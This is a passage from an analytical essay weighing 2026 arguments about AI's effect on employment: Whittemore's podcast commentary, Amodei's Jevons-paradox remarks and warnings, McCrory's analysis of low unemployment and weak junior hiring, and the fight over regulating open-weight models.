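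Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, makes a bolder version of the argument in the other essay Whittemore read on the 4 January episode of The AI Daily Brief, about infinite agents. Levie expects demand for many kinds of office work to rise tenfold or a hundredfold as AI makes it cheap. He says a ten-person firm that could never have afforded its own software can now build a prototype in days. He compares this with the growth of computing from hundreds of mainframes to tens of thousands of minicomputers and then millions of personal computers. Those are numbers of machines, however, and although cheaper computing also created many new occupations, it did not save the jobs of clerks who did calculations by hand.

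### If AI can do the new work too

Levie's forecast depends on people still having to supervise AI agents and fit their output into a larger piece of work. The clinic example likewise depends on staff still doing part of each visit. If AI handles the entire visit, staff hours fall to zero however many patients come. Amodei expects developers to keep automating the work that AI still leaves to people, and if they automate all of it, the jobs will disappear however elastic demand is.

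Whittemore's best reply is what he calls the human premium, the value people place on another person's trust, accountability and presence even where AI could do the task. Some human time would stay in the visit because patients want it. He had already argued in March that markets exist to serve human desires, and that if people want to deal with other people, businesses will provide that. His example was a 55-hour journey home from South America. AI was useful, but at nearly every critical point he looked for a human being, hoping to talk his way around the rules.

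That example is weaker than the principle because Whittemore wanted somebody with the discretion to make an exception, which an airline could give to an AI system or take away from its staff. The human premium is more convincing where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as with a live musician or a nurse who sits with a frightened patient.

Amodei is less sure here than on his other points, but he is still sceptical. Companies already use AI widely for customer service, and many people say they find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she thought Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. He accepts that a human touch matters in some work, but doubts that there is enough of that work to employ nearly everyone. Customers would also need money to pay for it, and most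 people get theirs from wages.

Whittemore's demand argument is strongest while AI does a large part of a job but a person must still do the rest. But he is most confident about the long run, when Amodei expects AI to do the whole job.

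## Anthropic's calmer message on jobs and Whittemore's view of the company, from May 2026

On 5 May 2026, five days before Whittemore's episode on healthcare and demand, Amodei made a similar argument at an Anthropic press briefing in New York on financial services. He shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase.

### Amodei and the Jevons paradox

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei cited the Jevons paradox. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the rest, until "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and they become about ten times as productive. He credited the argument to Alex Imas, the economist Whittemore had quoted in March, and to Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

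Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. The law explains the factor of ten, because people's share of the work takes as long as before. If AI does 99% of the job, the factor rises to 100, and customers would have to buy a hundred times as much to keep everyone employed, unless new tasks appear. The argument therefore becomes harder to sustain as AI improves.

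He quickly added the caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that an economy under that much strain could suffer a "big disruption". Lichtenberg thought this undercut the optimism, because customers need time to discover cheaper services and workers need time to retrain. Cheaper legal advice might also enrich a firm's partners while its first-year associates lose their document review work.

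Amodei again contrasted cutting costs with doing more, which he said "requires creativity". He and Dimon both supported some wage protection and government-funded retraining. Dimon's model was the American aid program for workers who lost their jobs to trade after NAFTA, though he conceded that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei might have changed his tone because new evidence had changed his mind, or because talk of a "bloodbath" had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing uncertain regulation. But Amodei's position had changed less than Lichtenberg assumed. He had used the same 90% example in October 2024, and in January 2026 he had accepted that the Jevons paradox applies while people still do part of the work.

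By June he was stressing the danger again. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay in which he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and companies to have the best chance to adapt. He asked for better data on displacement, incentives for companies to keep people employed, and a universal basic income or something like it if demand for labour falls permanently. According to Business Today (2026), he also wrote that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI copies human thinking so broadly. In a policy framework published the same month, Anthropic allowed for the possibility that AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, and cited scenarios in which the economy doubles while wages collapse.

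Anthropic probably wouldn't have published all this a month later if it were trying to drop an awkward subject. Amodei seems to have held both views since 2024, stressing one to bankers in May and the other to policymakers in June.

### McCrory's explanation for low unemployment

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, was more consistently calm. In a July essay on the social network X, he asked why AI had not increased unemployment. He wrote it in his own name but drew on 18 months of the company's research.

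The American unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. There was about one vacancy per unemployed person, and the share of people of prime working age who had jobs was close to its highest in decades. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), McCrory also found that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that workers were changing occupations no faster than before.

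National averages could hide rising unemployment in particular occupations, so McCrory looked at the ones where it should appear first. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) had introduced a measure called observed exposure, which combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for. McCrory updated the analysis and still found no unexpected rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate.

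He thinks AI is already big enough for economists to look for such effects. About 20% of firms, and 40% of those in the information sector, use it in at least one part of their business. Output per hour grew by 2% a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with 1.6% in the four years before the pandemic. Over four years, that 0.4-point difference adds up to only about 1.6% more output per hour, and AI may not account for all of it. If AI has changed production so little, low unemployment today is weak evidence about what would happen if it changed production a great deal.

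McCrory did find one possible warning sign, which was that companies had been hiring fewer young people in highly exposed occupations over the past year or so. This fits research by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. He was cautious about the cause because interest rates had risen sharply, trade policy was unpredictable and companies were still recovering from the pandemic. Employers were also hiring and firing few people, which is hardest on those looking for a first job.

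Unemployment figures are a poor way to detect this problem. Official US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer or lawyer. An extra 170,000 unemployed graduates would raise the national unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points. McCrory's evidence therefore rules out mass displacement so far, but there could still be a serious loss of opportunities for beginners.

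He attributes the low unemployment to AI being "skill-biased" and "labor-augmenting", meaning it helps skilled people most and makes their work more valuable. He divides a job into deciding what to do, doing the work and checking the result. He told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast on 17 June that AI has advanced fastest at doing the work, as transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. An accountant who knows the unusual cases gets more valuable work out of an AI agent than one who does not. In Anthropic's data, experts also succeed more often and recover better when Claude makes a mistake.

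McCrory points out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue. Large job losses are still possible, because an employer may need fewer people for the tasks that remain. He replies that jobs are not fixed bundles of tasks, and that people take on new work as AI does more of the old. In a survey of 81,000 Claude users, many said they had become more productive because they could do a wider range of things.

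He also argues that if Claude were good enough to work alone, people would not get better results after six months of using it. But people who get poor results may give up before then, which would make the remaining users look more skilled. Data on Claude's users also leaves out anyone an employer decided not to hire.

McCrory accepts that much of this could change. Models may become more reliable at tasks they now do badly, and agents may complete long and valuable projects without supervision. AI might also automate research, which in some economic models leads to explosive growth. He thinks a few essential tasks that AI cannot do would limit that growth and keep a large share of income going to workers. On *Odd Lots* he said AI was not yet a general substitute for mental work, but "perhaps that's the trajectory we're on".

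Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, called the essay a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory and Amodei disagree less than that suggests. Amodei had written in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027, while Amodei's original forecast runs until May 2030, so both could turn out to be right.

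### Newer evidence on beginners

In August, OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reported more direct evidence on hiring. The finance company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs compared AI spending with staff numbers at more than 21,000 American firms between early 2021 and early 2026. At the companies that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12%. The economist Anders Humlum argued that these companies would be hiring fewer people if AI were replacing beginners.

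Like the European study Whittemore cited in March, this may only show that growing companies buy more AI, but it makes it harder to blame AI for the whole decline in junior hiring. The economist David Deming suggested remote work as another cause. A beginner who works from home is harder to train, and a company that allows remote work can recruit experienced people from anywhere in the country. This effect will be hard to separate from AI's, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the computer-based jobs that AI can also do.

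In September, Anthropic's economists presented a model of how AI might affect American jobs, growth and unemployment. Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. On Anthropic's page *What will our economic future look like?*, readers can enter their own predictions about AI's abilities and see what kind of economy would follow. The model cannot settle the argument between Whittemore and Amodei, since they disagree about how much work AI will leave for people.

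### What Whittemore made of McCrory's essay

Whittemore devoted the main part of his 24 July episode, The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026), to the essay. He saw it as part of a trend over the previous couple of months of big AI companies reconsidering their expectations about job losses. He told listeners that McCrory was not speaking for Anthropic, but he still thought the opinion was significant.

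He found the evidence "extremely encouraging" and repeated that he was very optimistic about the long term. He also said that AI undeniably removes the need for certain roles, and that his real question was about the transition. He cannot learn from McCrory's data how painful the transition will be if it has hardly begun.

Whittemore read out a warning from the commentator Trace Cohen that the damage may appear in hiring before layoffs, with fewer junior posts and more expected of each employee. He agreed that team size was worth watching. He expects smaller, more nimble teams with wider responsibilities, but thinks the change will be gradual enough for companies to move most people to other work. That depends on companies having other work for them, and it doesn't help graduates who have not yet been hired.

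### Whether talk of job cuts causes them

Whittemore ended the episode by arguing that what people say about AI affects how companies use it. If everyone says AI is for cutting staff in half, and investors expect those cuts, executives will feel pressure to make them. If people talk instead about doing more and launching new products, more companies will do that. He called the effect "self-reinforcing", but gave no example of a company that had cut jobs because of what its executives had heard.

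To test the claim, researchers would need companies that have the same AI tools but hear different things about them. They could compare firms whose investors press for smaller workforces with similar firms whose investors do not. They could also look for firms that talk a lot about replacing staff but spend little on AI. If those firms stopped hiring beginners, the software could not be the cause, because they would barely be using it.

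The survey of hiring managers that Whittemore cited in March only partly supports the idea that talk about AI causes job cuts, because it shows that such talk affects how companies explain cuts. His suspicion of AI washing even counts against the idea, since a company that was going to cut jobs anyway did not need AI as a reason. The two are compatible only if a respectable excuse leads executives to cut sooner or more deeply than they otherwise would.

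McCrory's figures also fit the claim poorly. When the essay appeared, Amodei's warning had been public for 14 months and layoffs were still low. The talk might affect hiring more than layoffs, because a company can postpone recruiting graduates merely because it expects AI to improve. That could explain the weak hiring of young people, but so could high interest rates and remote work.

Amodei could answer that employers already know wages cost them money. In May 2025, Axios found scores of chief executives already working out when AI could replace people. But governments are unlikely to prepare for a problem that nobody mentions. The employment incentives he proposed in June would also change what is profitable for a company, which should matter more than the tone of the public debate. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, told *Odd Lots* that technology companies had usually told only optimistic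 stories about their products, and that social media had shown why this does not work.

Whittemore's claim is still somewhat persuasive, because a warning meant for Congress also reaches company boards. An executive looking for savings may treat "half of entry-level jobs" as a target. But a forecast can have bad effects and still be correct. If AI can replace most junior staff, a more cheerful public debate might delay the losses but would leave workers less prepared for them.

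### Fear, lobbying and open-weight models

Some of the reactions Whittemore read out on 24 July were about Anthropic's tone. The investor Julie Fredrickson was glad that somebody there was finally discussing how good AI is for professionals, and the technology commentator Robert Scoble praised "marketing that isn't full of fear". Whittemore said that for many people the most notable thing was Anthropic "releasing something positive for once". He clearly wants more optimism from the industry too. Earlier in the episode he had called a Meta advertisement about AI generic and slightly cheesy, but hoped Meta would show it everywhere because it at least tried to tell a positive story.

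The suspicion that Anthropic profits from fear was much stronger in the argument over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

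Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Both stood to gain from tighter scrutiny of those models. Critics called this regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. Whittemore attributed that charge to "the discourse in some places". He himself said only that it was fairly uncontroversial that Anthropic was lobbying for tough action on distillation.

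The dispute grew when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies signed a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI signed after criticism, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had declined to, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Whittemore covered the quarrel in his 28 July episode and its newsletter, The AI Daily Brief's *Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI and Against Anthropic* (2026).

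Anthropic's refusal did not surprise Whittemore. In June Amodei had said he was worried about anyone being able to download a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful system. Whittemore also said that most people assumed Anthropic was privately lobbying for a ban on open models, but he offered no evidence that it was. He recorded the episode on Monday afternoon, so it does not include the reply Amodei published that day.

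Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition, but would not stop a hostile government from building its own or a criminal from downloading one. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. An attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, for example, while a defence could take years.

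This answers the accusation about a ban, but only part of the broader charge. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within months of the American leaders. Stopping it would therefore help Anthropic's business as well as national security. But he rejected the measure that would have protected the company most directly, and he said testing should exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

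On the 28 July episode of The AI Daily Brief, Whittemore read out views from both sides. One investor thought the signatories were just scared of losing to Anthropic and OpenAI. The writer Packy McCormick respected Anthropic for not signing the letter and then lobbying against it in private. Whittemore's own criticism was mild and mostly concerned an Anthropic employee who had sarcastically looked forward to Nvidia and Microsoft giving away their own software. He thought snark would put off people who admired the company for standing on principle.

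He also passed on an observation from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI. People who do not believe in the dangers that AI developers describe will probably conclude that the developers invented them to protect their profits. Similarly, anyone who doubts that AI can replace office workers is likely to hear Amodei's forecast as advertising, whatever his motives.

Whittemore is not hostile to Anthropic. The description of a May episode of The AI Daily Brief, *Anthropic Just Reset AI Expectations*, said the company had just had one of the most consequential weeks of any AI developer. Around early September, the show described Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model as the new state of the art, but warned about heavy token use and restrictive limits.

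Amodei's public message did not become calmer on every subject. In September he called for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). Whittemore had already covered a similar proposal on 29 July, a letter in which more than 1,200 researchers and executives asked the US government to prepare the means for a slowdown in case progress escaped society's control. His description of the episode suggests that the fierce debate about the letter may be a reason for optimism. A slowdown would give workers and employers more time to adjust, which Lichtenberg thought was missing from Amodei's argument from the Jevons paradox.
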